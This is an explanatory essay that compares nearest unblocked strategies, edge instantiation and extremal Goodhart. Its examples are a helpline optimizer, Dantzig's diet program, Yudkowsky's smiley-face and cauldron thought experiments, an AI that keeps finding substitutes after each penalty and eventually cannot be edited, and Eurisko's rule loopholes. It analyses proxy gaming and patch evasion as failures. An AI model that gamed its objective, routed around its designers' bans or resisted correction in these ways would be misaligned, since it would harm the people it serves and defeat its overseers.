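# How nearest unblocked strategies relate to edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart

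## Goals, proxies and the three failures compared

A system that optimizes an imperfect goal can score well and still do harm. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, has several terms for how this happens, and three are easy to confuse. A *nearest unblocked strategy* is an option that a system turns to after a harmful one is banned, and that barely avoids the ban while doing the same harm. *Edge instantiation* is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme that the designer did not have in mind. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but stops tracking it once optimization leads to different conditions.

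### The basic terms, on a telephone helpline

Suppose a broadband company runs a telephone helpline, and its director wants callers to have their faults repaired and to feel they were treated decently. Her true utility is what she actually wants, written as a function that assigns a value to every possible state of the helpline and its callers. She cannot compute it, because callers rarely ring back to report that their connection still works a month later, and the call logs don't record whether they felt decently treated. So she uses a proxy, a measurable objective that takes the place of true utility, and picks the number of calls each adviser completes per hour.

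This is a reasonable choice. Last year her staff rang back a sample of callers and found that advisers who completed nine calls an hour had repaired more faults than advisers who completed five, mostly because people who know routers well are quick. Within that range, the count provided information about repairs but none about decency. Decency is therefore an omitted attribute, which is something the designer values that the proxy does not include.

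The director then buys software to run the helpline and sets it to maximize the count. The software is an optimizer, which means only that it compares options and selects among them by score. Its policy space is the set of courses of action it can find and carry out: scripts of questions, ways to order the queue, and rules about when to transfer a call. Optimization pressure is how hard it searches. Comparing twenty scripts is light pressure, and comparing every combination of script, queue order and transfer rule is heavy pressure.

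Constraints and penalties both limit the search. A constraint removes options. If the budget allows thirty advisers, no schedule with thirty-one is eligible. The constraint is binding if the software picks a schedule that uses all thirty but would pick a different one if it had a thirty-first. A penalty leaves an option available but lowers its score. If the penalty is five calls per complaint, a schedule that gains eight calls and causes one complaint still scores three higher, so the software will choose it. A constraint or penalty is a patch if the director adds it because of an unwanted behaviour that she has seen or foreseen. The limit of thirty advisers is not a patch, because it came with the budget.

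A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which somebody fitted or checked a proxy and those in which it is used. A storm that brings down half the lines in a county would cause one, since the callers and their faults would no longer resemble last year's. The software can also cause a shift itself, by driving the count far above anything in last year's sample. Extremal Goodhart concerns shifts of this second kind.

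At first the software compares a few scripts and finds that asking for the router's model number straight away saves about a minute. The average rises from seven calls an hour to eight, and repairs go up too. The company then lets the software change everything. It ends each call right after the greeting, which produces two hundred completed calls an hour and no repairs. When the director forbids it to disconnect callers, it transfers every caller to a recorded message, which the log also counts as a completed call. This produces a hundred and ninety completed calls an hour and still no repairs.

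### Perverse instantiation

The parent term, "perverse instantiation", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Perverse instantiation* defines it as an AI satisfying its goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. Bostrom counted it among the "malignant" failure modes, which involve human extinction. The reading notes *Superintelligence 12* point out that many other failures end with an AI that does not do much, whereas a malignant failure can happen only after someone has succeeded in building an unprecedentedly competent agent.

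The example in those notes is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It intervenes on their facial muscles or neurochemistry instead of on the things in the world that usually make them happy. *Superintelligence 12* grants that a machine this clever would know what its programmers meant, but argues that this doesn't help, because its goal is to produce smiles and not to do what they meant. Likewise, the helpline software could contain a perfect model of the director's wishes and would still select by the count, because that is what she gave it to maximize.

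A commentary on Bostrom's chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes the fault to the programmers' limited foresight. Whoever specifies a final goal may fail to anticipate all the ways of achieving it, partly because humans have many innate and learned biases. This is plausible, but it leaves the concept very broad, because an optimizer is useful mostly for finding solutions that its owner did not think of. The director did not anticipate the trick with the model number either, and she was delighted with it. The phrase "contrary to the intentions" picks out the bad results but doesn't identify the mechanism that produced them. The narrower terms are meant to identify it.

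### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Two of the narrower terms, edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy, come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote about them on Arbital, a website its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project ended in 2017, and the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move the public entries there. The entry on edge instantiation was last edited on 12 March 2016 and mentions a "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor problem", an earlier name for the nearest unblocked strategy, so both ideas are at least that old.

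In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesized that for most utility functions people might write down or teach to a machine, the maximum will lie at an edge of the solution space that looks to us like a "weird extreme". He classed this as a special case of perverse instantiation. Bill Hibbard had suggested that an AI might learn from pictures of smiling people to make humans smile. An AI that did this by working on the facial muscles of living people would meet the goal perversely, but the result would still be human faces of the usual size. Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that the AI would fill all the space within its reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Getting the most smiles requires making each one as small as possible, so pushing one quantity to its maximum drives another to its minimum, as happens to the length of a call on the helpline.

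Yudkowsky also claimed that the problem would survive most simple attempts to patch it, though he did not call it unsolvable. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how such a patch can fail. A decision criterion ranks some option X first, and the programmers add a penalty P that they believe covers everything objectionable about X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. On the helpline, X is disconnecting the call, P is the rule against disconnecting, and X′ is transferring the call to a recording. A post on the same subject, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, adds that the substitute may be "just as dangerous" as the behaviour that prompted the ban. It explains that the banned behaviour probably had high value under the original objective, which the ban does not change. Arbital compares this to people who keep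 to the letter of the law. When a profitable practice becomes illegal, they very often switch to a similar one that the statute just fails to cover.

The nearest unblocked strategy idea describes what tends to happen after a patch. Some patches may work, because the domain affects whether a close substitute exists and whether the system can find it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Extremal Goodhart takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For instance, a central bank might notice that the quantity of money and total spending move together, and start to steer spending by controlling the quantity of money. Banks and borrowers then adapt to the new policy, and the regularity it was based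 on weakens or disappears.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, argued in a LessWrong post of December 2017, "Goodhart Taxonomy", that the law covers at least four mechanisms. He and David Manheim then worked the post up into a paper. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, are candid about how loosely people had come to use the name. Campbell's law, on the corruption of social indicators that officials use for decisions, arguably came first, and the Lucas critique in economics is a close relative. They also concede that their categories do not match what any of these originally described. What they call a Goodhart effect is a collapse, brought on by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. Their four variants are these:

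- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for its noise, so the true value of the winner falls short of its score.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection for the proxy pushes the world into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: the person in charge intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the relationship.

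The first and second need only selection. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal G and so admits only states of the world whose metric M reaches a threshold c. Raising c is a simple form of optimization pressure. In the regressional case, M equals G plus random noise. The adviser at the top of last month's table is usually a good adviser who also had easy callers, so her score overstates her ability. Promoting her is still better on average than promoting someone from the middle of the table, so the director loses some accuracy and little else. This loss of accuracy is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

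Extremal Goodhart can be much worse, because past some point a higher score may go with a lower true value. The director's evidence covered five to nine calls an hour, and in that range more calls meant more repairs, because a high count came from a quick adviser who knew her routers. A count of two hundred an hour has some other cause, so that reason to expect more repairs no longer applies. The failure can occur without an adversary or random error in the count, but only if the proxy once tracked the goal over its usual range.

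### Why the three are easy to confuse

All three failures produce a high score and a bad result, which in this example means a high count and no repairs. The labels can overlap. Hanging up after the greeting is edge instantiation because it shrinks the call to almost nothing, and it is also extremal Goodhart because it takes the count far outside the range in which it was a meaningful measure. The recorded message is a nearest unblocked strategy, and it too is extreme and far outside the usual range. Hanging up could also be classed as causal Goodhart, because it raises the count directly without affecting repairs, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call metric manipulation. They note that their variants often occur together.

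The overlap between nearest unblocked strategies and edge instantiation goes back to the founding texts. In Yudkowsky's illustration of edge instantiation, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. After a patch limits how much material it may move, it builds other machines that flood the workplace again. He describes the second flood as a nearest unblocked neighbour and, in the same passage, as a new maximum on a new extreme edge. Both descriptions are right, since the first refers to the order of events, a ban followed by a substitute, and the second to where the substitute lies in the space of solutions.

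Labelling a failure correctly does not show whether the ban, the search or the measure caused it. In the helpline example, we can look for the cause by asking what would have happened if one element had been different. Without the ban, the software would have kept hanging up on people, so the ban explains why callers now hear a recording but not why nobody repairs their faults. If the software had compared only its first twenty scripts, the director would have kept her modest improvement and thought the count an excellent measure. If the proxy had counted only repairs that still held after a month, neither the hang-ups nor the recording would have scored anything, but a hard enough search might have found another way to damage something she cares about, such as treating callers decently, which the new count would still leave out.

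## Dantzig's diets and the flooded workshop: optimization that ends at an extreme

Edge instantiation is easiest to see in linear programming, where mathematicians can prove that the best solution lies at an edge. Linear programming means finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity, such as the cost of a shopping basket, when that quantity and all the limits on it are weighted sums of the amounts chosen. George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, in 1947. A few years later he tried using linear programming to plan his own diet.

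### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that he had moved to the RAND Corporation when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear program, run on RAND's IBM 701 computer, choose his meals from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He reasoned that people on a diet are always hungry, so he wanted to maximize the feeling of being full. Because no table lists that feeling, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water as a proxy.

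That evening Dantzig's wife Anne rang to ask what she should cook. He read out a list that she found a bit weird but conceivable, until he reached the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every gallon counted as solid food, even though vinegar is nearly all water. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and took it out.

The next day's menu contained 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The third menu included two pounds of bran, and Anne doubted that he would live to reach the hospital, so he capped the bran as well. The fourth menu replaced the bran with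 two pounds of blackstrap molasses and was otherwise almost the same. Anne was tired of the game by then, but she had found some good ideas in the menus. She put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig wrote this down almost forty years later as a funny story, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The textbook chapter *Optimized Diet* has him drinking only "several liters" of vinegar and calls the story one "whose truth is not entirely out of the question". Two pounds of molasses would also put him well over his calorie limit, since they contain about 2,200 calories according to a 1939 table of American food prices and nutrients reprinted in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*. Either Dantzig misremembered the quantity or his data had a different value. But the reasons he gives for each menu make sense, and they are the useful part.

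The program chose the vinegar and the bouillon cubes for different reasons. The vinegar came from a mistake in the data. One wrong entry among 500 would hardly matter to a man who picked his dinner at random, but a program that looks for the most dry weight per calorie will find it. The program could choose the bouillon cubes even with correct data. Two hundred of them fit under 1,500 calories if each has no more than seven and a half, which is about right for a stock cube. They are light, dry and salty, and the people who drew up the nutritional requirements had left out salt because they were writing for people who can taste their food.

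### Why the best diet lies in a corner

Dantzig's first test of the simplex method had also been a diet problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had asked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that would meet nine nutritional requirements for a year. He had no method guaranteed to find it, but by clever elimination he found a diet costing $39.93 in 1939 prices. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days working through the same problem with the simplex method and reached $39.69.

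A smaller version shows how the answer comes about. Suppose a man in 1939 may eat only wheat flour and potatoes, and needs 3,000 calories and 75 milligrams of vitamin C a day. From the prices and nutrients in Stigler's table, a pound of flour costs 3.6 cents and provides about 1,610 calories but no vitamin C. A pound of potatoes costs about 2.27 cents and provides 324 calories and 57 milligrams of vitamin C. If F and P are the pounds of flour and potatoes, the problem is to make 3.6F + 2.27P as small as possible while meeting these conditions:

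- 1,610F + 324P must be at least 3,000 (calories).
- 57P must be at least 75 (vitamin C).
- Neither F nor P can be negative.

On a graph with flour along one axis and potatoes along the other, each condition is a straight line with the diets it permits on one side. The diets that meet every condition form the feasible region, which has two corners. At one corner he eats just enough potatoes for the vitamin C and gets the rest of his calories from flour, and at the other he eats only potatoes.

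| Diet | Flour (lb) | Potatoes (lb) | Cost (cents a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Half the calories from each | 0.9 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Second corner | 0 | 9.3 | 21.0 |

The cheapest diet is the first corner. No diet between the corners can be cheaper than both, because prices don't change with quantity. If he starts from the middle row and replaces potatoes with flour, keeping the calories at 3,000, each calorie he swaps saves the same amount of money. He can therefore keep saving until any fewer potatoes would leave him short of vitamin C. If flour cost more per calorie than potatoes, he would save money by swapping the other way until he had no flour left.

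The price of flour can triple without changing the diet. Somewhat above eleven cents a pound, the diet switches to more than nine pounds of potatoes and no flour. At the exact price where the two foods cost the same per calorie, every mixture along that edge ties for cheapest, including the corners. With any number of foods, if a linear program of this kind has a best solution, at least one corner is best.

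This also explains why so few foods appear. With 77 foods, a corner is a point where at least 77 limits hold exactly. Stigler's problem has nine nutritional limits, and the rest state that the amount of each food can't be less than zero. So at a corner, the amounts of at least 68 foods must be exactly zero, which leaves at most nine foods in the diet. Stigler's own solution had five: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans.

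The same count applies to Dantzig's caps. Each cap adds a limit and can let one more food into the diet, usually with the capped food at exactly its maximum. If our man refuses to eat more than one pound of flour, the new cheapest diet has exactly one pound of flour and 4.3 pounds of potatoes. The cap is now a binding constraint, and the solution has moved to another corner because the program still doesn't optimize for balance.

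A corner solution isn't necessarily bad. Dantzig's work on linear programming began with planning for the air force, and a planner who wants the cheapest schedule should be glad to get it. According to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Stigler pointed out that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of foods. He wrote of his own diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". An extreme solution does damage when someone acts on it and it is extreme in something they care about.

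### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's hypothesis covers goals and limits of any shape, including goals that a machine has learned from examples. The corner result covers only linear ones, so it can illustrate the hypothesis but can't prove it. His best-known example, the galaxy full of tiny smiley faces, came out of a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that lasted about a decade.

The disputed proposal, from Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), was to first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result of that learning into far more intelligent machines as their innate values. This was broader than training an AI on pictures of smiles. Hibbard also anticipated one extreme solution. He warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could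 raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

By May 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing on a mailing list that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins could satisfy Hibbard's criterion. He said the AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It would come to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich set of values about its mother. He added that his own model of the world had never led him to consider replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording.

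I doubt that the analogy supports his conclusion. A better model of the world lets a system predict more accurately which actions will produce signs of happiness, but it doesn't by itself change what the system scores. A child's values do grow richer, but a child has a human brain. Whether a machine's values would grow in the same direction depends on how people build it.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than people do. He called the example contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

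Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* gives two answers, which are easy to confuse. The first is about learning. The AI can tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face, but that doesn't determine which of them it counts as a smile. Suppose its training examples are human smiles on one side and frowns, cats and boats on the other. A rule that accepts molecular smiley faces and a rule that rejects them can both fit all of these examples, because none of the examples is a molecular smiley face. Which rule the AI learns depends on how it generalizes.

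For the second answer, suppose the AI has learned what Hibbard asked for, a concept that covers exactly the human expressions he would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and its programmers will be delighted. Once it has enough power, it can fix a human face in a permanent smile and manufacture copies. This failure comes from maximizing the number of smiles, when Hibbard valued them as a sign of something else, and it happens even though the AI's concept of a smile is correct.

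Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face example, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he admitted a different error. Later versions of his proposal had an AI value people's long-term life satisfaction, and he now thought such an AI would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He said this made the argument about smiley faces moot. The error he admitted is close to Yudkowsky's second answer, though, because in both cases the system raises the score by changing people instead of improving their lives. By the end, he and Yudkowsky disagreed much less about maximization than about what a learned classifier would accept.

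### The cauldron, step by step

Yudkowsky's other example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom won't stop. Yudkowsky concedes in *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of his 2016 Stanford talk, that a cartoon is not evidence. But it is useful as a thought experiment, because we can change the goal one step at a time and check whether the flood goes away.

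In the simplest version, the agent's utility rises with the amount of water in the cauldron. 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workshop. Dantzig's vinegar has the same structure, since each extra gallon raised the score and nothing in the score penalized it.

Suppose the designer foresees this and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. This leaves room for the job she had in mind, since four buckets of water weigh 40 kilograms if each holds ten litres. The agent still causes a flood by building other agents to carry more water, because the limit applies only to what the first agent moves, while the utility function counts water carried by any agent.

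The designer might then blame the open-ended goal and replace it with one that an agent can only meet or miss. Utility is now 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 if it doesn't. But an agent can't be certain that the cauldron will be full, so it maximizes expected utility, which in this case equals the probability of success. Filling the cauldron once might succeed with probability 99.9%. Building more agents to keep refilling it, in case one breaks down or somebody removes some water, might raise this to 99.99%, so the agent builds them.

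The gain is nine ten-thousandths of a point. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky roughly scores what the designer really cares about, deducting ten points for a flooded workshop and a thousand for a death. The agent accepts the ten-point loss for that gain because its utility function doesn't include flooding. The talk *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, given by MIRI's Nate Soares, adds reasons the agent might keep pouring. The cauldron could have a leak, or "full" could turn out to mean slightly above the brim. An agent with spare resources and no other use for them has a reason to remove even these small doubts.

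The last proposal changes how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, which here means an expected utility of at least 0.999. Filling the cauldron once now passes, but so does flooding the workshop, and Yudkowsky points out that the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other. If another part of the agent ranks plans by its own score, that ranking may determine which plan the agent picks. For example, the routine that proposes plans might minimize disk space, and the plan with the shortest description might be a flood. The satisficer could also build a second agent that maximizes, since that plan would meet the threshold too.

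This step is weaker than the ones before it. An agent that maximizes the probability of success has a reason to choose the flood, whereas a satisficer only lacks a reason to avoid it. A satisficer that considers ordinary plans first and accepts the first one that passes will fill the cauldron and stop. To get the flood back, Yudkowsky has to add either a second stage that maximizes something or a poorly chosen threshold. The threshold is easy to get wrong. In his example, the plain plan succeeds with probability 99.9%, so it only just passes at 0.999, and a designer who asked for 0.9995 to be safe would rule out the plan she wanted. Satisficing can therefore work, but only if the threshold suits the task and no other part of the system pushes towards an extreme. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions, is a more careful attempt at the same idea.

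### Selection and ambiguity

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the workshop flooded because the instruction was unclear. On this view, "fill the cauldron" fits a modest plan and a flood equally well, and the designer may have been unlucky in which one she got. A little arithmetic shows why this account is wrong.

Suppose a million plans would leave the cauldron full, and ten of them flood the workshop. If the agent picked a plan at random, the chance of a flood would be one in 100,000, which most people would accept. Now suppose that those ten plans also have the ten highest scores, because they make it most certain that the cauldron is full. If the agent draws a random sample of plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it floods the workshop whenever the sample includes any of the ten. The chance of that is about one in 5,000 for a sample of 20 plans and 63% for 100,000, and a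 flood is almost certain for a million. The instruction is equally ambiguous at every sample size, so the risk rises only because the optimization pressure does.

Because the search selects bad interpretations rather than hitting on them by bad luck, a stronger search can find them even if they are extremely rare. A long run of good test results may show that they are rare, but that would be reassuring only if the trouble were bad luck. In Yudkowsky's smile example, the weak AI produces a perfect record because it can't yet find the bad interpretations, so its programmers would be measuring what it was able to do at the time.

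Ambiguity still plays a part. If the designer had stated everything she cared about, the highest-scoring plan would be the one she wanted. When she leaves something out, a bad plan can score well, and an agent searching for the highest score is likely to find it.

### When the hypothesis holds

Yudkowsky's account relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a capable optimizer need not share its designer's values, so most goals one could give it contain no concern for what she meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple, somebody could write them all down, and the most extreme solution by that measure would be exactly what we wanted. The problem therefore arises only when the goal leaves out something we value. Stuart Russell notes that optimizers often set variables missing from the objective to extreme values, and there are theorems on when this cancels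 everything the designer gained.

It also requires a search strong enough to reach an extreme solution, but an approximate search is enough when the near-best solutions are extreme as well. The diet Stigler found through elimination by hand cost only 24 cents, or about 0.6%, more than the optimum, and it was already the sort of diet that nobody would recommend. In Soares's talk, the broom likewise only has to find an action that scores relatively high.

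Stigler noted that a slightly higher cost would buy much more variety, so some ordinary diets cost only a little more than his minimum. But a program that stops slightly above the minimum won't favor an ordinary diet over an odd one at the same price unless something in the program distinguishes them.

The shape of the objective matters most. The argument about flour and potatoes depended on each swap being worth as much as the one before. Suppose instead that the man maximizes his enjoyment and tires of each food as he eats more of it. Let his enjoyment be 6F − 2F² + 8P − 2P², with flour and potatoes in pounds as before. The first pound of flour adds four points and the second adds nothing. His enjoyment is greatest at a pound and a half of flour and two pounds of potatoes. That diet has about 3,060 calories and 114 milligrams of vitamin C, which exceeds both requirements, and it costs 9.9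 cents, only slightly more than the cheapest diet. It lies away from every edge of the feasible region. A more powerful search would find the same diet, and a slightly stricter vitamin requirement wouldn't change it.

Such a peak is called an interior optimum, and the hypothesis is much weaker when an objective has one. Many things people want are like this, such as a comfortable room temperature or a moderate amount of salt. If Dantzig's measure of fullness had levelled off after a few pounds of food, his computed diet would not have included 500 gallons of vinegar.

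But a peak protects only the quantities that are in the objective. Our man's formula leaves out salt, so if he could choose from Dantzig's 500 foods, a moderate total of bread and potatoes might still come with a fatal amount of salt. The cauldron has the same problem. If we penalized every litre above or below four buckets, the amount of water would have an interior optimum. But a higher probability of hitting that amount would always be better, so the agent could still fill the workshop with machines that guard the water level. Applying the hypothesis to a real system therefore means checking, for each quantity that matters, whether it has a peak in the objective and whether the system can push it far.

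Dantzig's menus also show that an extreme solution can be replaced by one that is nothing like it. Bouillon cubes, which are not an ordinary substitute for vinegar, came after it simply because they were the next food with a lot of recorded dry weight for its calories. Only the last replacement, molasses for bran, looks much like a nearest unblocked strategy. The rest of the menu barely changed, and Dantzig explained the swap by saying that the nutritional contents of the two foods were "apparently" quite similar.

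## Eurisko's fleets and the patched happiness goal: a ban followed by a close substitute

In Arbital's main example of a nearest unblocked strategy, programmers tell an AI to produce human happiness and add a penalty each time it plans something terrible. The AI moves from one close substitute to another, whereas Dantzig's program made a swap like bran for molasses only once. The AI also has far more options than a list of 500 foods.

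### Happiness, one penalty at a time

The AI's utility function, U1, scores each course of action by the happiness it produces in human brains. The example assumes that the programmers have already excluded one extreme solution, building the smallest possible brains that can feel the most pleasure. Otherwise the AI might go straight to something like the tiny smiley faces, and we would learn nothing about bans.

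At first the AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, because these are the best ways it can find to make people happy. Encouraged by the results, the programmers improve the AI and give it more computing power. Its policy space widens to include giving people heroin, which scores higher than the jokes and becomes its best option, X1. The programmers notice the plan in time and add a penalty, P1, which subtracts 100 points from any plan in which the AI gives heroin to humans. The new utility function is U2 = U1 − P1.

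Some invented scores show what the penalty changes. Suppose the chores and jokes are worth 10 points, heroin 60 and cocaine 55.

| Stage | Options the AI can find | Utility function | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Chores | U1 | Chores (10) |
| First upgrade | Chores, heroin | U1 | X1: heroin (60) |
| First penalty | Chores, heroin | U2 = U1 − P1 | Chores (10) |
| Second upgrade | Chores, heroin, cocaine | U2 | X2: cocaine (55) |
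| Second penalty | Chores, heroin, cocaine | U3 = U2 − P2 | Chores (10) |

After the first penalty, heroin scores −40, so the AI goes back to its chores. But U2 equals U1 for every plan that doesn't involve giving people heroin, so cocaine keeps its 55 points, and the AI chooses it as soon as it is clever enough to think of it. The programmers then penalize every drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs, which is P2.

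The widening policy space makes the programmers' observations misleading. If the AI could have thought of cocaine from the start, it would have planned to use cocaine as soon as the programmers penalized heroin, and they could have kept adding penalties until no bad option was left. Instead, the AI behaves well for a while after each penalty, but only because of what it can find at the time, as in Yudkowsky's smile example.

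The AI next considers developing a new drug that isn't on the list, so the programmers penalize it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. Then it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin. When they extend the penalty to machines in general, it plans to pay humans to do it. They try penalizing involuntary drugging by anybody, but this gives the AI a reason to shut down psychiatric hospitals, so they have to write an exception for at least the nicer parts of those hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, and the programmers penalize that too.

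The AI returns to the landladies and all seems well. It keeps getting more intelligent, until nobody can edit it against its will. Then it finds that it can alter human brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies. No penalty applies, since nobody is administering or advertising a drug.

This round is worse than the others because the programmers can no longer respond to it. Arbital grants that the story might end less badly if the AI kept checking new kinds of plans with its users, didn't deceive them and let them edit its goal. But it advises against relying on this, and against starting from a goal of maximizing happiness by any method not yet excluded.

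Despite the word "nearest", the AI looks for the highest-scoring plan that remains after the ban, not the one most similar to heroin. That plan will resemble heroin only if similar plans tend to have similar scores. They often do, but Dantzig's vinegar and bouillon cubes are an exception.

### When to expect a substitute

According to Arbital, this should keep happening if the system searches for whatever meets some criterion and keeps that criterion when a ban blocks its first choice. An agent that picks actions by their consequences does this, but other kinds of search can too. A program that only replays a fixed list of actions doesn't look for a substitute when someone deletes one of them.

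The domain also has to be rich, meaning that it has too many relevant options near the banned one for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. A designer who wants to ban her program from playing in the centre can check the other eight squares before she writes the rule, and be certain that none is a second centre that her definition missed. Someone who bans heroin can't check every chemical and every trick that would have much the same effect.

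Finally, nobody has given the system a complete definition of what is valuable in the domain. Chess is too complicated for a programmer to list all the good moves, but she can state exactly which final positions count as a win. Her program may still play badly, but she won't have to keep patching the definition of winning. With happiness, the programmers can recognize a bad way of producing it when they see one, but they can't write down what all the bad ways have in common.

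Arbital adds a second chess example, about an early program that tries to win but isn't good at it. For some strange reason, it keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid this, it may well start throwing the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. The left edge is no more extreme than the right, and the queen is lost either way. So a nearest unblocked strategy can appear without a new extreme, as long as the ban leaves the underlying fault in place and the fault can show up in another way.

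An instruction like "make people happy, but not in any of those horrible ways" would ban the whole category at once if the AI had a complete concept of what is horrible. Arbital compares this concept to "poisonous", which is a single idea to us, although the set of molecules that won't poison a human has an extremely complicated shape. The word compresses that shape into one scale, and "horrible" does the same for ways of producing happiness. A few labelled examples are unlikely to specify the concept for an AI that lacks it, just as pictures of human smiles don't rule out molecular smiley faces.

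In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes something minus a list of improvised penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He took the problem as a reason to avoid explicit goals altogether. Yudkowsky suggested that their underlying disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. Christiano had proposed agents that choose whatever a human overseer would approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximize once someone worked out their design. Christiano's objection therefore limits where the problem applies, but it doesn't show that the penalties would work. He said he might not disagree with the basic view at all.

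### Eurisko's first fleet

The happiness example is a story, and its author chose what the AI would think of next. The best-known case of a real search facing a rule change is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat at Stanford University. It won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. Most of what we know about how it won comes from two papers that Lenat published in 1983, *EURISKO* and *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*.

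The game was the Trillion Credit Squadron version of Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, weapons and fuel. Battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. The domain was rich, since Lenat estimated about 50 choices per ship, with around ten possible values for most of them and up to 100 different ships in a fleet.

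Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and tried to work out from their differences why one had won. It turned the answers into rules of thumb that guided the next alterations. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), reports about 10,000 simulated battles, each lasting two to thirty minutes.

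The game's designers had built a linear programming model and concluded from it that the best fleet had about twenty giant ships. Most human players brought similar fleets. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and sank five. That left it with 81 ships against 15, and a few exchanges later it had 46 against one, though most opponents gave up early.

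Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Another loophole involved fuel tenders, the ships that carry fuel for the rest of the fleet. Every fleet had to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the fighting as tenders. Eurisko had a general heuristic that suggested letting one thing fill two roles, and applying it here led to the idea of using warships as tenders. When a front-line ship took moderate damage, it traded places with a fresh warship from the rear. Lenat says that the rules explicitly permitted this exchange, but that other players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a battle, when they had little left besides tenders.

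The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed and very agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Lenat or the program noticed its value when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle that its side had otherwise lost. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave only this ship at the front, withdraw and repair all the others, and start again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without a shot.

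### The rule change and the second fleet

The tournament directors were displeased and changed the rules for 1982. They prohibited the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless, and stopped ships from trading places so quickly. They also banned another Eurisko design, a fighter that could fly itself into battle without a carrier. According to Johnson, they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko still won, because many of the general rules of thumb it had learned in 1981 still applied.

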